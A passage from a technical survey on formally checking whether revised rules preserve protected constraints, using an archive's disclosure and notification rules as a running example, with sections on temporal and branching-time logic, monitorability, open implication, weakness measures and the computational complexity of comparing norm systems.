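This "until" is stronger than the everyday word. If *c* means that the patient consents, ¬*d* U *c* forbids disclosure before she consents and also requires her to consent at some point. If she never consents, the archive breaks the rule even if it never discloses her file. The *weak* until, written W, drops that requirement, so a drafter who means "no disclosure without prior consent" should write ¬*d* W *c*.

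A rule corresponds to the set of traces that satisfy it, which are all the traces outside its violation set. The new rule preserves the old one if every trace that satisfies the new rule also satisfies the old. A single trace that satisfies "new and not old" shows that the new rule doesn't preserve the old one.

The two versions of the notification rule are:

- **Old:** G(*d* → (*n* ∨ X*n* ∨ XX*n* ∨ XXX*n*))
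- **New:** G(*d* → (*n* ∨ X*n* ∨ XX*n* ∨ XXX*n* ∨ XXXX*n* ∨ XXXXX*n*))

A disclosure on day 0 followed by a notice on day 4 satisfies the new rule but violates the old one. Every trace that satisfies the old rule also satisfies the new one, so the new rule is strictly weaker, which agrees with the earlier test for deadlines.

Unlike the English, these formulas don't specify who gets the notice, so a letter to one patient also discharges the duty to notify another whose record the staff disclosed the day before. To prevent this, the drafter needs a separate *d* and *n* for each patient. Expressing a limit in hours and minutes requires a logic with clocks.

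### Searching for a counterexample

Nobody can list infinitely many infinite traces, but a program can search all of them at once with a *Büchi automaton*. This is a machine with finitely many states, some of which count as accepting. It reads a trace one day at a time and accepts it if it can visit accepting states infinitely often. The search has four steps:

1. Form the formula "new and not old". Here "not old" means that on some day staff disclose a record and send no notice that day or on the next three.
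2. Translate the formula into a Büchi automaton.
3. Look for a cycle that the automaton can reach from its starting state and that passes through an accepting state.
4. Write down the events on the way to the cycle and the events around it. Together they form the counterexample.

The easiest approach for the archive is to build one automaton for each half of the formula and run them side by side. The first follows the new rule by counting the days that have ended without a notice since the oldest unanswered disclosure, and it gets stuck if the count would reach six. The second detects a breach of the old rule. It waits, picks a disclosure, and moves permanently into an accepting state called "breach" once four days have ended without a notice. The first has six states and the second has five, so there are at most 30 combinations to search.

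| Day | What happens | Count under the new rule | State of the search for an old breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Disclosure | 1 | 1 day without notice |
| 1 | Nothing | 2 | 2 days without notice |
| 2 | Nothing | 3 | 3 days without notice |
| 3 | Nothing | 4 | Breach |
| 4 | Notice | 0 | Breach |
| 5 and after | Nothing | 0 | Breach |

From day 5 on, neither automaton changes state, so the search has found the cycle it was looking for. If any counterexample exists, there is one with a finite beginning followed by a loop, because an automaton with finitely many states must eventually repeat a state. If the search finds no such cycle, the new rule preserves the old one on every trace.

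Existing software can do this in a few lines of code. The program in *Testing the equivalence of two formulas*, from the manual for the temporal logic library Spot, translates one formula and the negation of the other into automata, combines them and tests whether the result accepts anything. Running the test in both directions shows whether one rule is weaker than, stronger than, equivalent to or incomparable with the other. A demonstration of the library, Spot (2026), also prints an accepted trace as a list of steps followed by the cycle.

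The checker can add background facts to the formula as conditions. If the archive's software notifies every patient the day after a disclosure, late notices can't happen and the revision passes. The checker must also run the usual consistency test, here by finding a trace that satisfies the new rule alone.

### Breaches that no monitor can observe

A *monitor* checks events against a rule as they happen. In Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), it reports "true" if the events so far guarantee that the rule will hold, "false" if they guarantee that it will fail, and "?" otherwise. Which verdicts a monitor can ever reach depends on the kind of rule.

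A rule is a *safety* rule if every violation becomes certain at some finite point and can't be repaired afterward. "No one ever discloses a sealed record" is a safety rule. So is "notify within three days", because if a disclosure happens and no notice has followed by the end of day 3, the rule has definitely been broken.

A *liveness* rule is one that no finite history can violate. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) defines liveness to mean that every finite trace can continue in a way that satisfies the rule. "After every disclosure, staff eventually notify the patient", or G(*d* → F*n*), is a liveness rule because however long staff have waited, they can still send the notice tomorrow.

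Suppose the trustees replace "within three days" with "eventually". The checker may well return the same counterexample, with notice on day 4, but this revision does more damage than the five-day limit. An auditor with a complete log can prove a breach of the five-day limit on the sixth day. Under "eventually", even a monitor that has recorded every event can't prove a breach after a patient has waited ten years. It can't confirm compliance either, since staff may disclose another record and never report it. According to *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010), most liveness rules have this problem.

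A duty to send one particular notice eventually is slightly easier to monitor. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) classes such rules as *co-safety*, meaning that whenever someone complies, a finite history proves it. The monitor can report "true" when the notice goes out, but only "?" until then.

Background facts can make some of these breaches observable. Bollig's monitor can use facts about the system to exclude futures that the rule alone leaves open. If the archive destroys patients' addresses after a year and can't notify anyone without them, "eventually" means within that year. A contract with a fixed final day also sets a deadline, although the checker then needs finite traces.

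"Eventually" is also weaker than any fixed deadline. Staff might send notice of the first disclosure after one day, the second after two days, the third after three, and so on, always sending each notice before making the next disclosure. They would satisfy "eventually" but break every deadline the trustees could set.

To detect whether a change has made some breaches unobservable, a checker can split the rule in two. A classic theorem shows that every rule about traces combines a safety rule with a liveness rule. Amjad and colleagues prove this in a new way and have checked all their proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle. For example, ¬*d* U *c* combines the safety rule "no disclosure before consent" with the liveness rule "consent eventually comes". The safety part covers exactly the breaches that a monitor with a complete view could catch. "Within five days" is purely a safety rule, whereas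 the safety part of "eventually" allows everything. An authority that wants breaches to be provable should therefore require the safety part of the new rules alone to forbid everything the protected constraint forbids.

A monitor also has to evaluate the rules as a whole. Suppose one clause requires staff to notify a patient eventually and another forbids them from ever sending notices. If the monitor checks the clauses separately on the first day, its verdict on each is "?", even though nobody can satisfy both. Amjad and colleagues discuss a similar case with "or", where the whole statement is certainly true although the verdict on each half is "?".

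A monitor's ability to detect violations also depends on other norms. If the trustees delete a duty to log disclosures, the ban on disclosure still forbids the same events, but the monitor may no longer detect them. Bollig describes systems in which an invisible error always leads to a visible sign, and others in which it never does. In one of his examples, the sign always appears, but there is no limit on how long it takes. An archive that depends on logs to enforce its ban should make the logging duty part of the protected constraint.

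### What must remain possible

Some rules are not about what happens but about what could happen. Suppose the archive lends researchers access to its database under the rule "it must always remain possible to revoke access". No set of allowed traces can express this. The argument compares two systems:

- In the first, the registrar can revoke access on any day, or leave it in place.
- In the second, the registrar has no way to revoke access.

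The first system complies and the second doesn't. In one of the first system's possible traces, the registrar never revokes access. That is the second system's only trace. If the rule were a set of allowed traces, it would have to include that trace, because the first system complies. The second system would then comply too.

*Branching-time logic* avoids the problem by describing the tree of possible futures instead of one future at a time. Its best-known version, CTL, puts A ("on all paths") or E ("on some path") before each temporal operator. If *r* means that the registrar revokes access, the rule becomes AG EF *r*, which means that from every point on every path, some path leads to a revocation.

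Suppose a revision shortens this to EF *r*. The registrar then only needs a way to revoke access at the start. As with permissions in two-party contracts, a counterexample has to be a whole system rather than a single path. One example is a system that offers a choice on the first day between revoking access and making it permanent.

*On the Logic of Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) adapts CTL to norms. It treats a set of norms as a set of forbidden transitions between states. It replaces CTL's "on all paths" and "on some path" with operators for "obligatory" and "permitted" under a given set of norms. Something is obligatory if it holds on every path that avoids the forbidden transitions, and permitted if it holds on at least one such path. Every state must keep at least one allowed transition, so nobody can reach a point where every move breaks a rule.

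In this approach, a checker can compare two rule sets by comparing their lists of steps. If every step on the old list is also on the new one, the new rules are at least as strong. The checker can also detect when someone has deleted a norm that applies only after a violation, which a comparison of violation sets misses. For example, suppose the archive forbids entering the strongroom without a permit, and also forbids anyone who has done so from copying a file there. Deleting the second ban removes a step from the list.

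A list of forbidden steps can express only safety rules. It can't express "eventually notify the patient", because each further day of waiting is harmless by itself. It can express "within three days" only if the state includes the number of days since the disclosure.

Forbidding more steps can also weaken a constraint that guarantees something will remain possible. Suppose the archive guarantees that the registrar can always revoke access without breaking a rule. A new ban on changing access rights during an audit would leave her with no lawful way to revoke access if an audit never ended. A checker that compared only prohibitions would pass the new rules, because they forbid everything the old ones did and more.

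### Agents that can't see the future

Comparing traces can flag a rule change as a weakening because it permits conduct that nobody would risk. Suppose the archive requires the clerk to lock the strongroom tonight, and a revision requires only that she lock it or that a guard come. She has to leave before she knows whether the guard will come, and she has no control over him, so she can be sure of complying only if she locks it.

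This revision fails the trace test because the clerk could leave the door open and still comply if the guard turned up. But she can be *sure* of complying with the new rule only by locking the door, which the old rule also required. This is the simplest example in Greimel's thesis *Open Implication* (Graz University of Technology, 2007), adapted to an archive.

*Open Implication* (Greimel, Bloem and colleagues, 2008) develops the idea for systems that react to an unpredictable environment. A *strategy* determines what the agent does after each possible history of inputs. It complies with a rule if every trace it can produce satisfies the rule, whatever the environment does. One rule *open-implies* another if every strategy that complies with the first also complies with the second.

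Their opening example comes from a project at the chip maker STMicroelectronics, which was verifying an arbiter, a circuit that receives requests and sends acknowledgements. Two of its requirements were:

- From some time on, the total numbers of requests and acknowledgements are equal.
- The number of acknowledgements never exceeds the number of requests.

A trace can meet the first requirement and violate the second. If the circuit acknowledges a request before it arrives, and one request then arrives, the totals end up equal. But no circuit can rely on that request arriving, so any circuit that guarantees the first requirement also guarantees the second.

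The same can happen when an editor adds a condition. Suppose that under the old rule, a clerk who releases a file may release nothing more until the next request. The new rule is the same but applies only "if requests never stop coming". A trace with two releases in a row and no further requests satisfies the new rule and violates the old one. But no strategy that follows the new rule can allow the second release, because the clerk never knows that the last request has arrived.

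Greimel and colleagues prove that the two tests disagree only about *clairvoyant* traces, in which the agent satisfies the rule despite making a choice after which no strategy could have guaranteed success. For a widely used class of specifications, their program searches for a counterexample that avoids such choices. It first finds the positions from which the agent can still guarantee compliance with the new rule, then looks for a path that stays within them, satisfies the new rule and violates the old one.

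They applied it to two specifications of an industrial bus, a shared channel over which devices communicate. Engineers wanted to generate circuits from the newer specification because it was easier to handle, but nobody had proved it equivalent to the old one. The program showed that the new specification open-implies the old, so any circuit built to the new one also meets the old. The engineers' tool ran out of memory beyond seven controlling devices with the old specification, but worked for up to 15 with the new one.

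The best test for the archive depends on how its agents behave. Comparing strategies is enough if the archive installs software only after proving that it will comply whatever happens. But a clerk might leave the door open and gamble that the guard will come. If the guard does come, she has broken the old rule but not the new one, so the archive can no longer discipline her. The trace test is therefore the right one for people who take chances and for anyone who judges conduct afterwards. It also takes less computation and is the safer default, because any revision that passes it also passes the strategy test.

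The result also depends on when the agent receives information. If the guard phones before the clerk leaves, the clerk can follow the strategy "lock the door unless the guard is coming". This complies with the new rule but not the old one, so the revision fails both tests. Greimel shows that two specifications can be equivalent for machines that react one step after an input but not for machines that react at once.

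Conflicting rules can produce a false pass when the checker compares traces, and false passes are even easier to get when it compares strategies. Suppose the new rule requires the clerk to lock the door tonight if and only if a guard comes tomorrow. Some traces satisfy this rule, so it passes a consistency test, but no strategy can guarantee it because the clerk must act before knowing whether a guard will come. The rule therefore open-implies every other rule, even one that nobody can satisfy. Before comparing strategies, the checker must confirm that at least one complies with the new rules.

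Greimel proves that if two rules are equivalent for strategies, they stay equivalent when an editor adds the same requirement to both with "and". The equivalence can fail with "or" and "not". An editor may therefore replace a free-standing duty in a list with an equivalent one without running the test again, but replacing a phrase inside an "unless" clause requires a new test of the whole sentence.

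### How much weaker?

An inclusion test can show that both "within five days" and "eventually" are weaker than "within three days", but not by how much. Each allows infinitely many histories that "within three days" forbids. In *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae*, Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2018) measure weakness by how fast the number of allowed histories grows with their length. They use the measure to choose among assumptions a designer could make about a system's environment. A weaker assumption is better for this purpose because the system will then work in more environments.

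If each day can go in *r* different ways, there are *r*ⁿ possible histories of *n* days. If a rule allows roughly *c*ⁿ of them, its score is log *c* / log *r*, and a higher score means a weaker rule. For a safety rule, this score equals a measure of size from fractal geometry, the *Hausdorff dimension* of the rule's set of traces.

They illustrate the measure with two rules that neither imply nor contradict each other. Three rooms can each be locked or unlocked, giving eight possible combinations each day. "Rooms A and B are always locked" allows two of them and scores log 2 / log 8 = 1/3. "Room C is always locked" allows four and scores 2/3, so it is the weaker rule on this measure. In two case studies of bus specifications, the score separated 89% and 79% of the pairs of formulas, whereas strict implication separated 64% and 69%.

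For the notification rule, each day can go in four ways, because staff may or may not disclose a record and may or may not send a notice. The three-day limit allows about 3.91ⁿ histories of *n* days. The scores are:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Notify within 3 days | 0.983 |
| Notify within 5 days | 0.996 |
| Notify eventually | 1 |
| No duty to notify | 1 |

The move from three days to five looks tiny, mainly because most of the counted histories contain frequent notices and so satisfy both limits. The score gives every history the same weight, however likely it is. The score also depends on the vocabulary. Adding an irrelevant feature to each day, such as whether it rains, raises the score of the three-day limit to 0.989 without changing what the limit requires.

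The last two rows show a bigger problem, since replacing "eventually" with no duty at all leaves the score unchanged. Cavezza and colleagues found the same for rules that require something to happen infinitely often, which all score 1. They therefore add a second number, which measures the traces that such requirements exclude. If two rules have equal first scores, the one with the lower second number excludes less and is weaker. For "notify eventually", the excluded traces score 1/2, because once staff have stopped sending notices for good, each day can still go in two ways. Having no duty excludes nothing, so the second number distinguishes these two rules.

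The pair of numbers still misses some strict weakenings. In one example from Cavezza and colleagues, the rule "always stopped" becomes "once stopped, always stopped". For the archive, this would change "the database is always closed to outsiders" to "once closed to outsiders, the database stays closed". The new rule lets the archive leave the database open forever, but both rules score 0. Cavezza and colleagues prove that the score always registers a strict weakening from one such step-by-step rule to another if, under the weaker rule, the system can always return to any earlier situation. The archive's weaker rule doesn't meet this condition, because once the database closes it can never reopen.

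The score can't show that a constraint has survived, and neither can a count of forbidden requests. Replacing "room C is always locked" with "rooms A and B are always locked" lowers the score from 2/3 to 1/3, but anyone may now leave room C open. The inclusion test has to come first. The score can then help the trustees choose between proposals that fail it.

Because the score measures long-run growth, it is also unaffected by what a rule allows for a limited time. Suppose the trustees change "no one may ever disclose a sealed record" to "no one may disclose a sealed record after the first 30 days". The score stays the same, even though staff could disclose every sealed record during those 30 days.

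## Which comparisons can be decided, and at what cost

A clerk can compare two versions of the archive's ban by reading 24 lines, and a program can compare its two notification deadlines by searching at most 30 combinations. Real rule sets are larger, and the work often grows much faster than the rules do. The rate of growth depends mostly on the form a counterexample takes. If it is a single request, it is short and easy to verify, but if it is a history, it may be long. For some kinds of rule, nobody can say in advance how large a counterexample might be.

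### Kinds of search

Computer scientists classify problems by how much time or memory an algorithm needs in the worst case as the input gets longer. The easiest problems here are in *P*, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Harder comparisons need different kinds of search:

- **coNP:** Whenever the new rules fail, a short counterexample exists, and anyone can verify it in polynomial time. To pass the new rules, the checker has to exclude every possible counterexample. Comparing simple bans like the archive's is of this kind, since one request is enough to show a loss. In *NP*, the mirror image, a short proof exists whenever the answer is yes.
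- **The second level of the polynomial hierarchy:** Verifying a counterexample takes a search of its own. An example is the test of whether staff can comply with all the new norms in every situation that the protected constraint covers. A counterexample is a situation in which they can't comply, and confirming it means trying everything they could do.
- **PSPACE:** The search may take exponentially long but needs only polynomial memory. A player who wants to know whether she can force a win at a board game has to try every move against every reply, but she only has to remember one line of play at a time.
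- **EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME:** The time may grow like 2ⁿ, or like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. For *n* = 10, the first is 1,024 and the second has 309 digits. *EXPSPACE* allows exponential memory, and *coNEXPTIME* allows exponentially long counterexamples.
- **Undecidable:** No algorithm always finishes with the right answer. A program may still be able to find every counterexample eventually, or every proof, but not both.

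A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The table gives the complexity of testing whether new rules are at least as strong as old ones. The rows on logic programs instead give the complexity of testing equivalence.

| What the checker compares | Cost in general | A cheaper case |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional norms in out1 to out4 | coNP-complete | In P for out1 and out3 if conditions and duties are plain lists of facts |
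| Standard deontic logic | PSPACE-complete | coNP-complete with a fixed depth of nesting |
| Conditional duties based on ranked worlds | coNP-complete | – |
| Skeptical constrained output, for one duty and one set of facts | Complete for the second level | – |
| Defeasible logic | coNP-complete over all sets of facts | Linear time for one set of facts |
| Logic programs, with any facts added | Complete for the second level | coNP-complete if one program has no "or" in its conclusions |
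| Logic programs, with any rules added | coNP-complete | In P if neither program uses "or" or "not" |
| Linear temporal logic | PSPACE-complete | coNP-complete with only "always" and "eventually" |
| Branching-time logic | 2EXPTIME-complete for CTL* | EXPTIME-complete for CTL |
| Strategies (open implication) | 2EXPTIME-complete | – |
| Real-time rules | Undecidable | PSPACE-complete if the old rule is deterministic |
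| Rules that relate several histories | Undecidable | EXPSPACE-complete if they only say "for all histories" |
| First-order rules | Undecidable | coNEXPTIME with two variables, 2EXPTIME if guarded |
| Consequences in a chosen vocabulary | Undecidable for two-variable or guarded rules | 2EXPTIME-complete for rules that are both |
| Access rights that commands can change | Undecidable | PSPACE-complete if commands create nothing |
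| Arbitrary programs | Undecidable | – |

### Conditional norms

Sun and Robaldo proved that entailment in out1, out2 and out4 is coNP-complete. To show that a set of *n* norms does not require *x* in out1 given certain facts, someone can describe, for each norm the facts don't trigger, a situation in which the facts hold and the norm's condition fails. She then describes one more situation in which people do everything the remaining norms require and *x* is still false. That takes at most *n* + 1 situations, and anyone can verify them by evaluating a few formulas.

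Two situations are enough to show that the archive's auditor exemption weakens the constraint. In the first, an auditor requests a sealed record, so the fact that the record is sealed doesn't trigger the new rule. In the second, somebody discloses the record, and no triggered norm forbids it.

Deciding entailment is coNP-hard in general, because an empty set of norms requires *x* exactly when *x* is a logical truth, and testing for logical truth is coNP-complete. But if every condition and duty is a list of facts joined by "and", deciding entailment takes polynomial time for out1 and out3, since it mostly involves checking whether one list contains another.

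Sun and Robaldo could only place out3 between coNP and a somewhat larger class, because their algorithm applied the norms in rounds, feeding duties back in as facts. In 2023, Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas settled the question in *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* by replacing the rounds with a guess about which norms end up triggered. For each remaining norm, the counterexample contains a situation in which the facts and all the triggered duties hold but that norm's condition fails, which proves that no further norms are triggered. At most *n* + 2 situations are needed, so out3 is coNP-complete too.

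Comparing two finite rule sets is also coNP-complete, because a counterexample is still short. The new set is at least as strong as the old one if it yields every pair in the old set, so a counterexample consists of one old pair and the situations showing that the new set doesn't yield it.

Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas also turn each entailment question into a single propositional formula for a SAT solver. The formula contains several copies of each variable, one for each situation in a possible counterexample. For 20 new norms, it has 22 copies of each variable in out1 and out3, and two in out2 and out4. Comparing 20 old norms with 20 new ones takes 20 questions, far fewer than computing a basis for each old norm would take, although each question is longer.

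The counterexamples are also easy to read. A shorter version of the paper, *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi (Extended Abstract)*, has an example based on European data protection law. Data processing must be lawful, unlawfully processed data must be erased, and lawfully processed data must not be erased. When processing is unlawful, these norms don't require killing one's boss, as they would if they contradicted each other and therefore required everything. Two situations show this. In the actual situation, the processing is unlawful, so the third norm doesn't apply. In the ideal one, the processing is lawful, the data is erased, and the boss is alive.

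Permissions can be harder to check. Something is dynamically permitted if a new ban on it would clash with existing norms. Sun and Robaldo show that deciding whether this holds is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The checker has to find a situation in which the ban would cause a clash, then confirm the clash.

Lennart Åqvist's logics rank worlds to capture duties that apply after a violation, and deciding validity in them is no harder than in propositional logic. Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent (2024), in *Dyadic Obligations*, proved that validity in a basic logic of this kind is in coNP and that every invalid formula has a counterexample of polynomial size. Rozplokhas (2024), in *LEGO-like Small Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics*, extended the result to all four of Åqvist's logics and showed that they are coNP-complete.

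### Obligations about obligations

Standard deontic logic is harder because it allows nesting, as in "it ought to be permitted that patients see their files". Each layer introduces another set of ideal worlds. In *The Complexity of Poor Man's Logic*, Hemaspaandra gives a formula that stays short as *n* grows but is true only in models with a separate world for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of *n* facts. The problem is PSPACE-complete. It is in PSPACE because a checker can explore the tree of worlds one branch at a time.

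Rule books rarely nest obligations more than once or twice. Halpern's *The Effect of Bounding the Number of Primitive Propositions* (1995) proved for several related logics that limiting the depth of nesting makes consistency NP-complete. The same reasoning applies to standard deontic logic, because a tree of fixed depth needs only polynomially many worlds. Entailment is then coNP-complete. If the vocabulary is also fixed, entailment can be decided in linear time.

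Hemaspaandra found that a set of obligations and permissions is consistent exactly when every two of them are consistent, provided the statements contain no "or" and apply "not" only to simple facts. A checker can therefore decide consistency in polynomial time by testing every pair, however deep the nesting goes. To test whether such a set still entails the archive's ban, the checker adds "disclosure is permitted" and looks for a conflicting pair. The method doesn't cover conditional duties, because "if *p* then *q*" means "not *p*, or *q*".

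### The cost of exceptions

In constrained output, which sets conflicting norms aside, a duty holds skeptically only if it follows from every maximal consistent subset of the norms, meaning every consistent subset to which no other norm can be added without a conflict. A counterexample is a maximal subset that doesn't yield the duty. Checking that a subset is maximal takes further searches, which puts the problem on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

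Sun and Robaldo use contradictory norms to prove that the problem can't be easier. For each of several facts, one norm requires the fact to be true and another requires it to be false. A final norm requires a formula Φ, which also mentions other facts. Each largest consistent subset contains one norm from every contradictory pair, and it includes Φ only if the other facts can make Φ true. Φ is therefore a skeptical duty exactly when every choice of norms from the pairs leaves some way to satisfy it. Questions of this "for every … there is" form are the standard hard problems of the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

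The results so far cover a single set of facts, but a revision has to be safe for every set. Steen notes that nobody has found a proof theory for constrained output, so the checker can't just derive each old pair from the new rules. But if the protected constraint is one fixed duty with a condition, checking every situation adds no new level of complexity, because the checker already goes through every largest subset and now goes through every combination of a situation and a subset. Testing whether the new rules impose a duty whenever the old ones did is harder, because the checker also has to work out when the old rules imposed it. That can raise the complexity to the third level, but no higher.

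Defeasible logic, where rules defeat each other according to priorities, takes much less computation for a single case. *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* (Maher) shows how to compute every conclusion in time proportional to the length of the rules. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) shows that the time remains linear when permissions can act as exceptions to obligations. By contrast, skeptical reasoning in default logic, an older system for rules with exceptions, is on at least the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

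The comparison is still coNP-complete, because it requires searching for a set of facts on which a ban has disappeared. Given such a set, a checker can quickly confirm the loss by running both versions. But thirty yes-or-no features, any of which may be blank, allow about 206 trillion sets. Rules can also test whether the facts satisfy any propositional formula, so finding a set on which two versions differ can be as hard as finding facts that satisfy the formula.

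The linear-time result also assumes that rules contain no variables. Maher treats a rule about any person, record and room as shorthand for one rule per combination. In an archive with 100 people, 10,000 records and 20 rooms, one such rule stands for 20 million. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020), which presents a version of the logic designed for very large rule sets, gives linear time without variables and exponential time for arbitrary theories.

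Maher points out that from the single rule "*p* if *p*", one can prove neither *p* nor that *p* is unprovable. A drafter could exploit this gap. Suppose the archive adopts two rules, "a person is cleared if she is cleared" and "a cleared person may disclose sealed records". Nobody can then prove that a person is cleared or that her clearance is unprovable. The permission is therefore never discarded, and unless the ban has priority, the ban no longer yields a prohibition for anyone. A checker that looks only for new permissions would miss the loss of the prohibition.

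For logic programs, the most demanding of three comparisons is, oddly, the easiest to decide. *Semantical Characterizations and Complexity of Equivalences in Answer Set Programming* (Eiter, Fink and Woltran, 2005) confirms that strong equivalence, where two programs must agree whatever rules anyone adds to both, is coNP-complete. Uniform equivalence, where people may add only facts, is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Ordinary equivalence, with nothing added, is also complete for that level, as *Characterising equilibrium logic and nested logic programs* (2009) shows for a broad class of programs.

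Both tests use pairs of sets (*X*, *Y*). A counterexample to strong equivalence is one pair that passes for one program and fails for the other, which is quick to verify. Uniform equivalence is harder to decide because the checker may also have to establish that no other passing set lies strictly between *X* and *Y*, which takes another search. According to *Dual-normal Logic Programs* (2015), deciding uniform equivalence drops to coNP-complete if one program never has "or" in its conclusions. It makes sense to test for strong equivalence first, since any programs that pass are also uniformly equivalent.

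The contrast is greater when rules contain variables. Eiter and colleagues recall that ordinary equivalence is undecidable for Datalog, a simple rule language used in databases, while uniform equivalence is decidable.

### Histories and strategies

Comparing two rules in linear temporal logic is PSPACE-complete. The automaton for "new and not old" can have exponentially many states, but each one takes little space to write down. The search can therefore guess a path one step at a time instead of building the whole automaton. It stores only the current state, the state where the loop began, and a step count.

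*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) reports Sistla and Clarke's 1985 proof that the complexity of satisfiability in this logic depends on the operators used. With only "always" and "eventually", satisfiability is NP-complete, which makes comparing two rules coNP-complete. Satisfiability is PSPACE-complete with "until".

A short rule can require a long formula. "Within 365 days" is hardly longer than "within 3 days", but its formula has to include 365 separate days. If drafters can write deadlines as ordinary numbers, the worst-case complexity rises from PSPACE to EXPSPACE.

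Branching-time rules take more computation to compare because a counterexample is a tree of possible futures. For CTL, the comparison is EXPTIME-complete. In the richer logic CTL*, "on all paths" and "on some path" can apply to a whole linear-time formula, as in "on some path, the registrar revokes access infinitely often", which makes the comparison 2EXPTIME-complete.

Open implication, which compares the strategies that comply with two rules, is also 2EXPTIME-complete for linear temporal logic. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that deciding whether any strategy can guarantee compliance with a rule is 2EXPTIME-complete. Open implication is at least as hard, because a rule open-implies an impossible rule exactly when no strategy can guarantee compliance with the first rule. This complexity is another reason to compare traces first and turn to strategies only when the trace test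 fails.

### Rules with clocks

A 72-hour deadline is awkward to represent as a sequence of days. Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced the standard model for such rules, the *timed automaton*, and published its full theory in 1994. It is a finite-state machine with clocks that it can reset and compare with whole numbers. To check "notify within 72 hours", it starts a clock at the first unanswered disclosure and reports a breach if the clock passes 72 before a notice goes out.

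Alur and Dill proved that testing whether any timed history satisfies such a rule is PSPACE-complete, so a checker can still test a rule for consistency. But they proved that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of timed rules, whether one guarantees the other.

No general method can compare timed rules, because it would also decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Time is continuous, so any number of events can fit into an hour. A history can therefore record a program's run on a computer with unlimited memory, one step per hour. Every symbol that a step leaves unchanged has to reappear exactly one hour later. Let the old rule be "the record contains an error", and let the new rules allow everything. A timed automaton can express the old rule, since it only has to guess where the error is and time an hour from there. The new rules preserve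 the old one exactly when every possible record contains an error, which means that the program never halts.

Several restrictions make the comparison decidable again:

- **A deterministic old rule.** If the automaton for the protected constraint never has to guess, the checker can reverse it to recognise violations, and the comparison is PSPACE-complete. The new rules can be any timed automaton. "Notify within 72 hours" qualifies, because its clock starts and stops at fixed events.
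- **No exact times.** The proof depends on the phrase "exactly one hour later". A logic called MITL allows "between 24 and 48 hours later" but not "exactly 24 hours later", and comparing its rules is EXPSPACE-complete.
- **Whole units.** If the archive counts only whole hours, it can use linear temporal logic. The checker will then miss any change smaller than an hour.

An authority can therefore keep the test decidable through the way it drafts the protected constraint, without restricting what others may propose.

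### Rules that relate several histories

Suppose visitors must not be able to work out whether the archive holds a file on a particular patient. No single history can break this rule. If a clerk says "come back tomorrow", whether that reveals anything depends on what she would have said if the file didn't exist. Rules like this, which control the flow of information, apply to sets of histories. *HyperLTL* extends linear temporal logic to express them by adding the quantifiers "for every history" and "there is a history".

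The archive could write its rule in two ways:

- For any two histories in which a visitor makes the same requests, the visitor sees the same replies, whatever files the archive holds.
- For every history in which the archive holds the file, there is another that looks the same to the visitor and in which it doesn't.

Bernd Finkbeiner and Christopher Hahn showed in 2016 that whether the comparison is decidable depends on the form of the rules. It is decidable if both the old and new rules use only "for every history". When the new rules fail to preserve an old rule about pairs, some set of histories obeys the new rules but contains two that break the old one. Those two still obey the new rules without the rest of the set, because a rule about every history still holds when some are removed. The checker therefore only has to search for two histories, which is a problem in ordinary temporal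 logic. The comparison is EXPSPACE-complete because a rule may relate many histories at once.

Discarding histories doesn't work when the new rules have the form "for every history there is another". Each history then requires a second, which requires a third, and together they can record the steps of an unlimited computation. Finkbeiner and Hahn proved that even checking whether such a rule is consistent is undecidable. The comparison remains decidable if only the old rule has this form and the new ones have the form "for every history".

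Forbidding more conduct can break a rule of the second form, just as it can break a guarantee that something stays possible. Suppose clerks say "come back tomorrow" both when they hold a file and when they're busy. A new rule requires them to answer at once unless they hold a file. The new rule permits fewer histories, but "come back tomorrow" now reveals that the clerk holds a file.

### Rules about every person and thing

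So far the checker has worked with a fixed list of features, but a rule like "Every record has a keeper" applies to any number of records. Such rules need *first-order logic*, which has variables for individual things along with "for every" and "there is". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that entailment in this logic is undecidable, which means no program can always determine whether one statement follows from others. A program that lists all possible proofs will eventually find a proof if the new rules entail the old one, but it may run forever if they don't.

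Pure bans are an important exception. For example, "no one may disclose a record that names someone they treat" mentions a person, a record and a patient. Suppose the new rules and background facts also use only "for every", never "there is", and contain no functions such as "the supervisor of". If the new rules don't entail this ban, some situation obeys them but contains a person, a record and a patient that together break the ban. The new rules would still hold if everyone and everything else were removed, so the checker only has to consider situations with at most three individuals, plus any that the rules name.

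This argument fails for a rule like "Every record has a keeper", because removing the keeper breaks the rule. If each keeper must have a supervisor, and each supervisor must have another supervisor, a counterexample may have to be infinite.

Logicians have found fragments of first-order logic that allow some of these rules and remain decidable. In the *two-variable fragment*, a formula uses only two variables, though it can reuse them. In the *guarded fragment*, "for every" and "there is" range only over things that stand in a stated relation, as in "for every record and its keeper". According to *Querying the Guarded Fragment* (2013), testing guarded rules for consistency is 2EXPTIME-complete, and EXPTIME-complete if no relation connects more than a fixed number of things. Testing entailment has the same complexity. The ban on disclosing records of people one treats is in neither fragment,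 because it needs three variables and no single relation connects all three individuals.

Exceptions can make even these fragments far harder to decide. *Circumscription* reads rules so that as few things as possible count as exceptional. Lutz and Manière (2024), in *Adding Circumscription to Decidable Fragments of First-Order Logic*, proved that entailment remains decidable provided that circumscription minimizes only properties of single things, such as "is exempt". For two-variable rules, the complexity rises from coNEXPTIME to a version of that class in which verifying a counterexample takes a further search. For guarded rules, it rises from 2EXPTIME to TOWER, where no exponential tower of fixed height bounds the running time.

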